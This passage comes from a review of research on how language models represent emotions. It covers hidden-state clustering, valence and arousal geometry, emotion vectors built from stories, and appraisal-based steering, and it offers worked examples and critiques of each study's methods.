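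Choi and Weber then dropped any emotion with fewer than 100 correct answers, which left 20 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral. Remorse, embarrassment, nervousness and grief were dropped for both models. The study therefore shows that hidden states separate many emotions well when the model names them correctly, but it leaves out the pairs that Iyer and colleagues found most mixed.

Multidimensional scaling turns the distances into a map, placing the emotions so that distances on the map match the measured ones as closely as possible. On these maps, neutral sat near the point of a V, with positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Choi and Weber rotated and rescaled each map to fit people's valence and arousal ratings of emotion words. The fit was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. They found a similar V in Llama-3-70B-Instruct,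 a much larger model, with a significant fit in 34 of 80 layers.

They also estimated how many dimensions the distances require, using the participation ratio, which, like effective rank, measures how many directions the variation is spread across. It was about 17 for Gemma, but it could be this high because of the distance measure. Twenty points that are all equally far apart have a participation ratio of 19, and accuracies between 90% and 100% make every pair look almost equally far apart.

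Errors like Llama-3.2-1B's broad answer to "I love your flair!" may not be only a matter of wording. Choi and Weber looked at comments that raters labelled with one emotion and the models with another. The hidden states for these comments lay closer to the boundary between the two emotions than those for correctly labelled comments did. In early layers they were slightly nearer the raters' label, and in late layers slightly nearer the model's answer. At least some errors thus accompany an intermediate representation and are more than a failure to find the right word. The study doesn't rule out that the comments were borderline for people too.

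### A subspace from rewritten sentences

Reddit comments differ in topic and style as well as emotion, and any of these differences can influence the clusters. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, reduced this problem with an artificial dataset in which each neutral sentence had been rewritten to express several emotions. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence and found the directions along which these averages varied most. These directions define a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full hidden state. They did this for versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, then tested the subspaces on eight human-written datasets, including GoEmotions, tweets, news headlines and German plays.

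The first direction resembled valence, with happiness and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other. Reichman and colleagues interpreted the next three as dominance, approach or avoidance, and arousal. They based these interpretations on where emotions fell along each direction, so the names are less precise than the measurements. For GoEmotions in Llama 3.1, the order of emotions along the first direction was very stable from layer to layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for the next two directions.

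Linear probes in this subspace identified the emotions in human-written text with an average accuracy of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model and on whether the text was in English. That was above chance but far from reliable. The average direction for each emotion in human-written text was close to its direction in the artificial sentences, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94.

The distances between emotions transferred less well. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, about half the layers showed severe distortion. Reichman and colleagues conclude that the overall directions are consistent but the finer relationships can be warped. A small distortion could leave joy far from anger but still erase the difference between two kinds of sadness. The study's steering experiments and main analyses used nine categories, including sadness, fear and envy but not guilt, shame or remorse,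 so the subspace may lack directions that separate those three.

### Hierarchies in the models' answers

Coarse and fine distinctions can coexist if emotions form a hierarchy, with optimism and pride under joy, for example. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues looked for such a hierarchy in models' output probabilities in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences with varied emotions, added the words "The emotion in this sentence is" to each one, and recorded the probability each model gave to each of 135 emotion words.

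For every pair of words, the researchers multiplied the two probabilities for each sentence and added up the results. The total is high when a model assigns high probability to both words for the same sentences. They placed optimism under joy if joy accounted for more than a set share of optimism's combined total with all the words, and if that share was larger than optimism's share of joy's combined total. For example, if the threshold is 30%, optimism counts as a kind of joy when joy makes up 40% of optimism's total and optimism makes up 10% of joy's.

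GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. The trees became larger and deeper from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B to 405B, and words from the same human-made emotion group tended to share a parent. The 70B model also produced a deeper tree than the 8B model with real GoEmotions comments. But the correlation between the models' groups and those on the human-made emotion wheel did not rise steadily with size. It was 0.38 for the 8B model, 0.64 for 70B and 0.51 for 405B.

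The method's second condition has a weakness. The two shares have the same numerator, so the condition holds whenever joy has the larger total. A word can become a parent because the model uses it often, even if its meaning is no broader. Common words are often broad, so the trees would look sensible even if they reflected only how often the model uses each word.

Okawa and colleagues also clustered the models' hidden states. Larger models again had more hierarchical clusters, but these did not match the psychological groups. The researchers took this mismatch as a reason to prefer their trees. It also suggests that a hierarchy in a model's answers may not reproduce the arrangement inside the model.

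Their other test shows how much the choice of labels matters. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of the 135 words without using the word itself, and Llama 3.1 405B had to name the emotion. It chose the exact word 15.2% of the time and the right group, out of six, 87.1% of the time. The sadness group has 37 words, so many wrong answers were presumably close in meaning, and the scenarios may also have suited several words equally well. Llama 3.1 405B is more than 40 times as large as any model that Iyer and colleagues studied, but its coarse and fine scores still differ widely.

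### Whether the models compress emotion too much

Iyer and colleagues mainly find that broad differences, especially valence, organise the hidden states more strongly than many of the dataset's finer distinctions do. They call this "overcompression", define it relative to the GoEmotions labels, and are careful about what they conclude from it. The term also suggests that fine distinctions have been lost and that the models lose more than they should.

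The probe scores count against the first claim, because no probe could have told most of the 27 emotions apart if the hidden states had kept only valence. In the remorse and sadness example, the clusters missed the labels completely even though nothing had been compressed. Weak clusters show that a distinction is small compared with other differences. It may be small because the model barely represents it, or because the emotions lie along a continuum, as Cowen and Keltner's reports did. Iyer and colleagues consider both explanations and regard the probe scores as partial support for the second.

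The second claim needs a human standard for comparison. The human ratings also divided mainly by sentiment and grouped fear with nervousness. Raters of the same comment barely agreed about nervousness, so a model that mixes it with fear could be reflecting the evidence in the text. Iyer and colleagues could not test this because they kept only the final label for each comment. GoEmotions includes every rater's choices, so someone could apply the same analysis to the ratings and the hidden states to see which separates emotions less finely.

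The data also make a coarse result more likely. More than a third of the comments were neutral, and common categories have more influence on where KMeans places the cluster centres. Iyer and colleagues did not repeat the full analysis with balanced categories or without neutral comments. They also removed comments with several labels, which were the most likely to show how a model handles mixed feelings.

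A more basic problem is that short comments often contain too little information to identify a specific emotion. The story of the forgotten job application includes who caused the loss, who suffered from it and what the woman might have done instead, but a Reddit comment of a dozen words rarely includes all of that. "I feel terrible about it" could express remorse, sadness or embarrassment, so a model would be right to represent it as simply negative. A low score could therefore mean either that the model missed the difference between these emotions or that the text didn't contain it.

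It is also unclear whether larger models separate emotions more finely. The match between clusters and the 28 labels did not improve steadily from 1 to 9 billion parameters. The hierarchies grew richer up to 405 billion parameters, but they were based on output probabilities, mostly for sentences that another model had written. None of these studies applied the same clustering analysis across both ranges, so the finding about small models can't be assumed to hold for much larger ones.

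The evidence supports the narrower claim that, when these models are asked to identify an emotion, valence is the largest difference in their hidden states, and smaller differences carry some information about the specific emotion. Testing whether they separate remorse from sadness would require a probe trained to distinguish the two, using equal numbers of texts for each. The texts would need to be matched in wording and intensity, with enough context for a human reader to tell the two emotions apart.

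## Emotion vectors extracted from written stories

Stories can supply context that short comments often lack. A researcher who asks for a story about guilt also knows in advance which emotion it should contain. Sofroniew and colleagues used such stories to build emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several later studies copy or adapt their method.

### From stories to vectors

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, including "happy", "sad" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote one-paragraph stories about a character experiencing that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. This produced 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they contained the intended emotion.

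Claude then processed the stories while the researchers recorded its hidden states at every layer. For each story, they averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then. They then averaged the results over the 1,200 guilt stories to get a typical hidden state for a story about guilt.

That average also reflects everything the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction. To remove it, the researchers subtracted the average over all 171 emotions:

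raw guilt vector = average over guilt stories − average over all 171 emotions

The result may still contain differences that have nothing to do with emotion. The researchers therefore collected emotionally neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. They took enough of these directions to cover half the variance in the neutral transcripts and removed them from every emotion vector. If p is one of these directions, with a length of 1, then:

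cleaned vector = raw vector − (raw vector · p) × p

The part in brackets is the vector's projection on p. The researchers repeated the subtraction for each direction.

Suppose there are only three emotions and each hidden state has two numbers. Neutral transcripts vary only in the first number, which rises with the amount of dialogue, so p is (1, 0). The average over the three emotions is (4, 4).

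| Emotion | Average hidden state | Raw vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | (7, 1) | (3, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Sadness | (4, 2) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Relief | (1, 9) | (−3, 5) | (0, 5) |

In this example, cleaning raises the cosine similarity between guilt and sadness from 0.71 to 1. If guilt stories contain more dialogue because guilty people confess and apologise, removing the dialogue direction also removes part of what distinguishes guilt. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so much more of them remains after cleaning. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold for the raw vectors. That is reassuring about the general picture, but cleaning could still remove a small distinction between two similar emotions without changing those findings.

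The vectors also depend on the list of emotion words. Each vector describes how one emotion differs from the average of the others, so the 171 vectors add up to zero. Adding fifty more words for sadness would shift the average and change every vector.

Using the same story topics for every emotion keeps topic from causing differences between the vectors, but the events in the stories still differ. A story about guilt, unlike one about sadness, usually needs someone to have done something wrong. The guilt vector may therefore combine the feeling with the wrongdoing before it and the apology after it. Combining them is a reasonable way to capture a general concept of guilt, but the vector alone can't show which of them the model is responding to.

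*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) had earlier used averages in a similar way. It took six emotional versions of each scenario, subtracted their average from each, and combined the results across scenarios. A probe separated the emotions perfectly even at the earliest layer, which suggests that the wording may have revealed the emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues checked which words each vector would make Claude more likely to produce. The "guilty" vector most strongly favoured "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed", while the "sad" vector favoured words and word fragments related to mourning, grief, tears and loneliness. They also wrote 12 prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, a user forgot their mother's birthday and she found out they had been at a party. Claude's hidden states just before its replies generally matched the vector for the intended emotion. The 12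 emotions included guilt and sadness but not shame or regret, so this test can't show that the "guilty" vector is specific to guilt.

### The arrangement of the 171 vectors

The researchers applied PCA again, this time to the emotion vectors, to see how the emotions were arranged. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones.

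The researchers compared these components with people's ratings of emotion words from a 1977 study, which covered 45 of the 171 words. The first component correlated with valence at r = 0.81 and the second with arousal at r = 0.66, so they shared about 66% of their variation with valence and 44% with arousal, respectively. When they divided the vectors into ten clusters, one contained joy and excitement, another sadness and grief, and a third anger and hostility.

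Sofroniew and colleagues do not consider this geometry "particularly surprising". They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, might show a similar structure if applied to the same stories or even to the emotion words. They treat the geometry as a sanity check that the vectors contain meaningful information about emotion. The geometry is good evidence that the method works, but such a general arrangement could arise without a detailed understanding of any one emotion.

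### A replication on Gemma

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The base version had not been through the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones using the same emotion words, topics and prompt. In a sample of 300, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none named it.

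The first two components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance about two-thirds of the way through Gemma, the depth at which Sofroniew and colleagues also took most of their measurements. The first correlated with valence (r = 0.72, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.85) and the second with arousal (r = 0.67, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.80). The intervals were wide because only 45 words had ratings. Claude's values fall inside both, so Gemma's lower valence correlation is not evidence that its arrangement is less like people's.

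Hollowell nevertheless did not count arousal as replicated, because only valence stayed stable when the set of emotions or the layer changed. When Hollowell repeated the PCA on the 45 rated words alone, arousal was no longer on the second component. With random sets of 27 emotions, it moved off that component about two-thirds of the time. In the first 27 layers, its correlation with the second component switched between positive and negative. Gemma does contain information about arousal, since a model fitted to several components at once matched people's ratings at r = 0.89.

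The clusters were also unstable. The clustering method starts from random positions, and Hollowell ran it 50 times to see how much the groups changed. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance, averaged 0.686 between runs. "Mortified" and "embarrassed" were among the words that changed groups most often. In one run, Gemma had a cluster for guilt and self-reproach and another for low mood, while Claude's cluster for despair and shame covered parts of both. The boundary is too unstable to show that Gemma separates guilt from sadness better than Claude does.

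Hollowell could not reproduce the test with the 12 implied emotions. The intended emotion did not have the highest reading in any of the 12 scenarios. After Hollowell adjusted for each vector's baseline, the intended emotion was among the top 15 in every scenario, but Hollowell doesn't count this as a success because he chose the adjustment after seeing the first result. Hollowell also took the readings at the last token of the user's message, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues took them at the last token before the assistant's reply, where Claude's readings better predicted the emotion of the reply.

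The vectors were also unreliable at the level of single tokens. Hollowell ran them over 47,274 documents and found the token on which each vector was strongest. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". The true share of misleading tokens is probably higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining words fitted the emotion. Random directions peaked on these four kinds of token even more often (66%), so part of the problem comes from looking only at the most extreme readings. Many of the numbers came from labels such as "NAME_1", which one dataset used to hide people's names.

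The passages around these tokens usually matched the emotion, but most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" did not. A high reading across a passage is therefore better evidence of an emotion than a spike on one word.

### How much the words alone explain

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it before any layer has taken the context into account. Hollowell built emotion vectors from these embeddings, using the same stories and steps. Their geometry already resembled the geometry deeper in the model. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at the main layer, and the first component correlated with valence at r = 0.48. Arousal was mostly missing, with r = 0.18.

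Averages of embeddings ignore word order. Apart from the pronoun forms, an average treats "she forgave him" and "he forgave her" alike, even though a different person does the forgiving. Much of the geometry therefore doesn't require the model to work out who did what, which is essential for telling guilt from anger. The vectors from later layers may also contain that information, but their overall arrangement doesn't prove that they do.

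*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applies the method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The emotion vectors had nearly the same arrangement in all six models. Hollowell could match an emotion's vector in one model to its vector in another almost perfectly, using a single rotation and rescaling fitted to other emotions.

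A comparison based only on word frequencies makes that result less impressive. Hollowell split the 100 topics in half and tried to match each emotion in one half to the same emotion in the other by how often each word appeared in the stories. This worked for about 88% of the 171 emotions, even after Hollowell removed the emotion names. Claude evidently uses a recognisable vocabulary for most of these emotions, and results from different models may agree partly because the models were given the same words.

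Instruction tuning changed the overall arrangement very little, but it moved some emotions more than others. At all three model sizes, "regretful" and "guilty" were among the six words that shifted most on the valence and arousal axes, and "remorseful" was in the top 13. Hollowell tested whether tuning generally moves such moral emotions and found no clear effect, but the test included only seven.

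### Different stories and procedures

All of these results come from stories written by Claude. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which model writes the stories. They had two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then measured both models on both sets of stories. The table gives the correlations of the first component with valence and the second component with arousal.

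| Study | Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
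| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The last four rows show the highest value at any layer, so they look somewhat better than they would if the layer had been chosen in advance. They also use a different set of human ratings. The comparison between the two sets of stories is more reliable, because the models and method stayed the same. Valence was strong with either set of stories, but arousal was more than twice as strong with the Gemma stories in Apertus and nearly twice as strong in Gemma. Because Apertus also did better with Gemma's stories, the effect can't come simply from models understanding their own writing better. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma may vary the intensity of its stories more, but they didn't test this.

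The results also depended on the layer. In Apertus, the valence correlation was near zero in the first half of the model and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, with the Apertus stories, it peaked early, fell to near zero by layer 18 of 42, and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. Following the two-thirds rule would have meant measuring Gemma-4-E4B after the drop. The similarities between its emotion vectors stayed fairly stable throughout, so information about valence may have remained in the model even though the first component no longer correlated with it.

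Shifting the choice of layer by one can change the results. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, two-thirds of the depth is layer 17.33, which Hollowell rounded to 17. The base model's correlation with arousal was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. Using layer 18 almost eliminated an apparent increase in this correlation from the smallest base model to the largest.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares two ways of obtaining the hidden states for 20 emotions. In one, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong recorded its hidden states halfway through each story. In the other, the model read three prepared passages per emotion, and Jeong recorded the hidden states at the last token. The average cosine similarity between different emotions was 0.36 to 0.63 when models wrote and 0.60 to 0.67 when they read, and it was lower for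 writing in all seven models where both methods could be compared. Jeong treats lower similarity as better separation and concludes that writing works better.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing, because the texts, the number of examples and the position of the token also differed. Lower similarity is also an uncertain measure of quality, because random noise would make the vectors less similar without making them better at identifying emotions.

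Jeong also found no negative similarities between opposites such as happiness and sadness, and suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence. A simpler explanation is that Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over emotions. Subtracting a neutral average can leave all the vectors pointing partly in the same direction, because they share whatever distinguishes emotional text from neutral text.

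In the earlier example, if neutral text averages (0, 0), sadness is at (4, 2) and relief at (1, 9), with a cosine similarity of 0.54. Measured from the average over emotions instead, they are at (0, −2) and (−3, 5), with a similarity of −0.86. Vectors measured this way add up to zero, so if they have equal length, their average similarity must be slightly negative, about −0.05 for 20 emotions. Jeong's positive values therefore don't show that small models lack a valence axis, and Hollowell found one in Gemma 2 2B, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.76. Jeong also describes the original study as using sparse autoencoder features, but its emotion vectors came from ordinary hidden states.

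In a follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong raises another problem with the comparison, which is that the first study stored the weights of its two largest models at lower numerical precision than the others. The follow-up also found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the emotion arrangements of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, despite clear differences in their behaviour. According to Hollowell, Jeong's work shows that differences in implementation can reduce agreement between studies to as low as 0.02 or 0.03. Two studies of emotion in the same model can therefore produce different results because of how they measured it.

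### Beyond valence and arousal

The first two components leave about 59% of the variance unexplained in Claude's emotion vectors and about 60% in Gemma's. This unexplained variance could include much of what separates guilt from sadness or shame.

The third component still partly reflects arousal. In Gemma 2 27B, it accounted for 11.6% of the variance, almost as much as the second, and combining the two raised the correlation with arousal from 0.67 to 0.75. The third component may also represent dominance, or how much control a person feels they have, which is how Reichman and colleagues interpreted one of their components in other models. Hollowell did not test this in Gemma, although the 1977 ratings include dominance. Even if the third component represents dominance, it might not distinguish guilt from sadness, because Ellsworth and Smith found that feeling in control and feeling responsible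 had different effects on guilt.

Hollowell's study of six models also estimated how many dimensions the vectors use. One measure, the participation ratio, was about 7 for the smallest models and 8 for the largest. Another, based on each emotion's distance from its two nearest neighbours, was about 4 at every size. Neither result had an error estimate, but both are well above 2 and far below 171. A classifier that assigned new stories to the nearest of the 171 emotion averages worked about equally well at every size, so the larger models' extra dimensions did not clearly help tell emotions apart.

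These measures count dimensions but do not show what the dimensions represent. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain information specific to each cluster as well as valence and arousal, and Hollowell does not settle which distinctions the extra dimensions represent. No one appears to have published a test of whether story-based vectors still separate guilt from sadness after the valence and arousal directions are removed.

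### Whether near-synonyms have usable differences

The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.987 in Gemma 2 27B. If both vectors have a length of 1, their difference has a length of about 0.16. Even this small difference could be meaningful, but it could also arise because Claude tends to choose slightly different words when asked for a scared character rather than an afraid one.

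Hollowell searched natural text for the 20 passages where each vector was strongest, with mixed results. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Sixteen fear-related vectors had only 72 distinct peaks among their 320 top results, often in passages about bodily signs of fear such as a racing heart. At their strongest, these vectors worked more like a single fear detector than like sixteen separate ones.

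Hollowell also measured how closely pairs of vectors rose and fell together across 723 documents. Pairs with higher cosine similarity generally did so more closely, with a correlation of 0.907 between the two measures, but quiet negative emotions with similar meanings tended to appear one at a time even though their vectors were close. The small differences between these vectors may therefore correspond to real differences in text, though Hollowell did not check whether each vector was active where a reader would choose its emotion word over similar ones.

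More distinct emotions are easier to separate. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested vectors for anger, disgust and fear in a model that describes images. Adding each vector mainly raised the probability of words for that emotion, with little effect on words for the other two. Unpleasantness alone can't explain this result, because all three emotions share it. But anger and fear are described with different words and usually have different causes, so separating them doesn't show that the same method would separate guilt from remorse.

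It also matters whether people can make the distinction. Few readers could explain a consistent difference between "afraid" and "scared", so it matters little if a model treats them as the same. Guilt and shame are a better test because they usually differ in what they are about. One could subtract the shame vector from the guilt vector and add the difference to the model's hidden states while it completes a story. If the model uses the distinction, the character should become more concerned with the harm and with making amends, and less with what others think. No published experiment appears to have tried this with story-based vectors.

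### Mixed feelings as sums of vectors

The woman who forgot her friend's application may feel both guilty and relieved. If emotion vectors combine by addition, her story should produce roughly the guilt vector plus the relief vector, each scaled to the strength of that feeling.

In the three-emotion example, adding the cleaned guilt vector (0, −3) to the relief vector (0, 5) gives (0, 2), which points in the same direction as relief and has a projection of −2 on the guilt vector. A researcher who measured only guilt would conclude that there was less of it than in an average emotional story, even though it was present at full strength. Real vectors have more dimensions in which the two emotions can differ, but the vectors for opposite emotions still have negative similarities, so each emotion will tend to lower the measurement of the other.

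One could instead estimate how much of each emotion best explains a hidden state. This works well when the vectors are clearly different, but with near-synonyms, many combinations fit almost equally well. For example, a story containing only fear could be described as various mixtures of "afraid", "scared" and "frightened".

Work in related areas suggests that combining emotion vectors can be useful. *CoCoEmo* (2026) controls mixed emotions in synthetic speech by adding vectors for single emotions in chosen proportions. Its vectors come mainly from differences in how a voice sounds, so they may not combine the same way as vectors from written stories.

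*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the question because it steers a text model, Llama 8B. It uses sparse autoencoder features, which are components that a separate network extracts from the hidden states. The study tried five combinations of features each for joy and adoration, and for each emotion it found one combination that an automated judge recognised. For joy, this combined a feature for excitement with one for reverence. But the goal was a single recognisable emotion, whereas a mixed state such as guilt with relief would require both feelings to remain identifiable.

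A direct test would compare stories in which the woman feels only guilt, only relief, or both, keeping the events as similar as possible. If mixed feelings behave as sums, the vectors from the first two sets of stories should predict the vector from the third. Mixed feelings may instead have their own representations, as bittersweetness might if it is more than happiness plus sadness. Apparently no one has published a test of this with story-based vectors, and Hollowell lists steering with summed vectors among the experiments still to be done.

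## Appraisals as the components of an emotion

Every story-based vector starts from an emotion word. A researcher can instead describe an emotion by its appraisals, the judgements about a situation that help determine what a person feels. On scales from 1 to 5, the woman who forgot to post her friend's application might rate the event 1 for pleasantness, 5 for her own responsibility and 1 for anyone else's. If a postal worker had thrown the envelope away, she would find the event just as unpleasant, but would rate her own responsibility 1 and the postal worker's 5. Appraisal theory predicts that she would feel guilty in the first case and angry in the second.

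Describing an emotion by its appraisals also works for feelings that have no common name, and it shows which judgement two emotions differ on. If a language model represents emotions through appraisals, changing one judgement inside the model should change the emotion it infers. Tak and colleagues were the first to test this in a model's hidden states.

### Events rated by the people who lived through them

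Their experiments needed texts with ratings for both emotions and appraisals. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) describe such a dataset, crowd-enVENT, in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*. They asked native English speakers to recall an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, describe it, and rate it on 21 appraisals. The 13 emotion labels include sadness, guilt and shame, but not regret. GoEmotions doesn't have separate labels for guilt and shame.

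One person wrote "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", labelled the feeling pride, and rated the event 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, the extent to which someone else caused it. Another wrote "A housemate came at me with a knife", labelled the feeling fear, and rated the event 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency. Neither description names an emotion, so readers have to infer it by judging what the event meant to the writer. Troiano and colleagues illustrate this with "the tyrant passed away" and "my dog passed away", which both report a death but suggest relief and sadness respectively.

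The dataset has 6,600 descriptions, and five readers also rated a subset of 1,200. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) uses the same data and gives the same totals. Tak and colleagues instead give 6,800 descriptions and 23 appraisals, but their appendix lists only 21.

Human readers chose the writer's own label about half the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. The ten models that Tak and colleagues tested chose it about 40% of the time or more when limited to the dataset's labels. Many of the descriptions evidently fit more than one emotion.

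Attempts to improve emotion classifiers with appraisals have had mixed results. According to *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023), an earlier team reliably detected appraisals in written accounts of events but could not use them to improve emotion prediction. Troiano and colleagues did get an improvement by combining the two. Appraisals may still be relevant when adding them doesn't help, because a classifier trained only on emotion labels may already pick up the same information from the text.

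### Where the models gather emotional information

Before studying appraisals, Tak and colleagues looked for the operation the model uses to identify the emotion. Probing and patching whole hidden states had both pointed to about layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B, so they then patched the outputs of attention and the feed-forward networks separately.

Patching attention transferred the emotion mainly in layers 9 to 11. Patching the feed-forward networks had its largest effect in slightly later layers. The other nine models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, also showed this pattern in their middle layers. Tak and colleagues infer that attention collects emotional information from the description and brings it to the last token, where the feed-forward networks process it.

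They checked this by replacing the outputs with zeros or with random vectors of the same length. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell sharply when they disrupted attention at layer 10, but disrupting it in later layers had little effect. They also recorded which tokens received the most attention from the last token. Layer 9 was the first layer where these tokens were the emotionally important words in the description.

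To test whether the middle layers were just following the prompt's format, the researchers kept the format but asked for the first word of each description. Attention in the final layers mattered most for that task. The format is therefore an unlikely explanation, but copying a word is much simpler than interpreting an event. A stricter control would ask another question about the event's meaning, such as whether it happened at work. If layers 9 to 11 were equally important for that question, they would be gathering the event's meaning in general.

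In the early layers, a probe that could use curved boundaries did considerably better than a linear probe. This suggests that the model already has some of the emotional information before the middle layers, but in a less accessible form.

### An appraisal as a direction

A rating from 1 to 5 calls for a different kind of probe from the one that chooses between emotion labels. For each appraisal at each layer, Tak and colleagues trained a regression probe:

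predicted rating = v_a · x + b_a

Here x is the hidden state, v_a is a list of weights for appraisal a, and b_a is a constant. The predicted rating rises fastest in the direction of v_a. In Llama-3.2-1B, these predictions improved until about layer 10, like those of the emotion probes.

Appraisals often occur together, however. People who reported anger usually rated the event as both unpleasant and caused by someone else. A vector for other-agency may therefore point partly towards unpleasantness, and adding it would change both judgements at once. Tak and colleagues remove this overlap before they intervene:

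z_a = (I − P_−a) v_a

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The matrix P_−a extracts the part of v_a that can be built from the other appraisals' vectors. The formula subtracts that part, leaving z_a, the part of v_a specific to appraisal a.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and there are only two appraisals. The vector for pleasantness is (1, 0) and the vector for other-agency is (−3, 4). The part of (−3, 4) that lies along the pleasantness vector is (−3, 0). Subtracting that part leaves z = (0, 4).

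To intervene, Tak and colleagues rescale z_a to length 1, multiply it by a strength β, and add it to the hidden state. The table compares this with adding the original other-agency vector in the same way. In both cases, β is 5, the starting hidden state is (1, 1), and the constants are zero.

| Intervention | Hidden state | Pleasantness reading | Other-agency reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
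| Add the original vector | (−2, 5) | −2 | 26 |
| Add z | (1, 6) | 1 | 21 |

The original vector lowers the reading for pleasantness, so a resulting increase in anger could come from the unpleasantness alone. Using z changes only the reading for other-agency.

The result depends on which other appraisals a researcher includes. The people in crowd-enVENT rated their own responsibility and their own control separately, but the two ratings tend to go together. Removing control from the responsibility vector keeps only what distinguishes responsibility from control. This is useful for cases like the driver who forgot the brakes, but it may leave very little. Rescaling then enlarges the remainder. If the other-agency vector in the example were (−3, 0.1), z would be (0, 0.1), but rescaling would make it shift the hidden state as far as (0, 4) does. Much of such a small remainder may be noise.

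### Changing appraisals at layer 9

Tak and colleagues made these changes in Llama-3.2-1B and compared how often the model chose each emotion before and after. These are the main results at layer 9:

| Change | Emotions the model chose more often |
|---|---|
| More other-agency | Anger |
| Less other-agency | Guilt |
| More pleasantness | Joy and pride |
| Less pleasantness | Sadness, guilt and anger |
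| More pleasantness and more other-agency | Joy |
| More pleasantness and less other-agency | Pride |
| Less pleasantness and more other-agency | Anger |

The changes match appraisal theory well. Lowering pleasantness made several unpleasant emotions more common, and changing other-agency separated anger from guilt. Smith and Ellsworth earlier found the same division in people.

According to the paper's appendix, pride replaced joy when the researchers raised pleasantness and lowered other-agency. The main text leaves out that they lowered other-agency. It says that combining other-agency with pleasantness produced pride and no further joy, which appears to contradict a figure caption that says pleasant other-agency produced joy. The appendix resolves the contradiction, and its result makes more sense because people are usually proud of what they have done themselves.

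The appendix also reports that lowering other-agency, presumably together with pleasantness, increased guilt and fear, with no anger. Guilt would be expected, but the fear suggests that the intervention was not specific to guilt. In another combination, making a pleasant event less predictable changed the model's answers from pride to surprise.

The experiment is less informative about guilt and sadness. Tak and colleagues introduce self-agency as what separates the two emotions, but the interventions they report change pleasantness, other-agency and predictability. Lowering other-agency does not necessarily raise self-agency, because the cause could also be bad luck. Among Ellsworth and Smith's students, guilt was lowest when events were beyond anyone's control. If lowering other-agency had only removed blame from other people, some of the unpleasant events should have become sad instead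 of guilty. The increase in guilt suggests that the other-agency vector may run from other people's responsibility to one's own, which would make it a less pure measure of other-agency than its name implies.

The model outputs a single label in all these tests, so an increase in "guilt" answers doesn't show that it would write a more remorseful letter or have a character offer to make amends. The abstract that Tak and colleagues published in 2025 refers to controlling emotion inference, which fits the experiment better than the preprint abstract's description of the method as a way to shape emotional text generation.

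### Whether appraisals cause the inferred emotion

Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only correlate with emotions in the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals instead. Their method leaves both possibilities open because it removes the other appraisals from each appraisal vector but does not remove the emotions.

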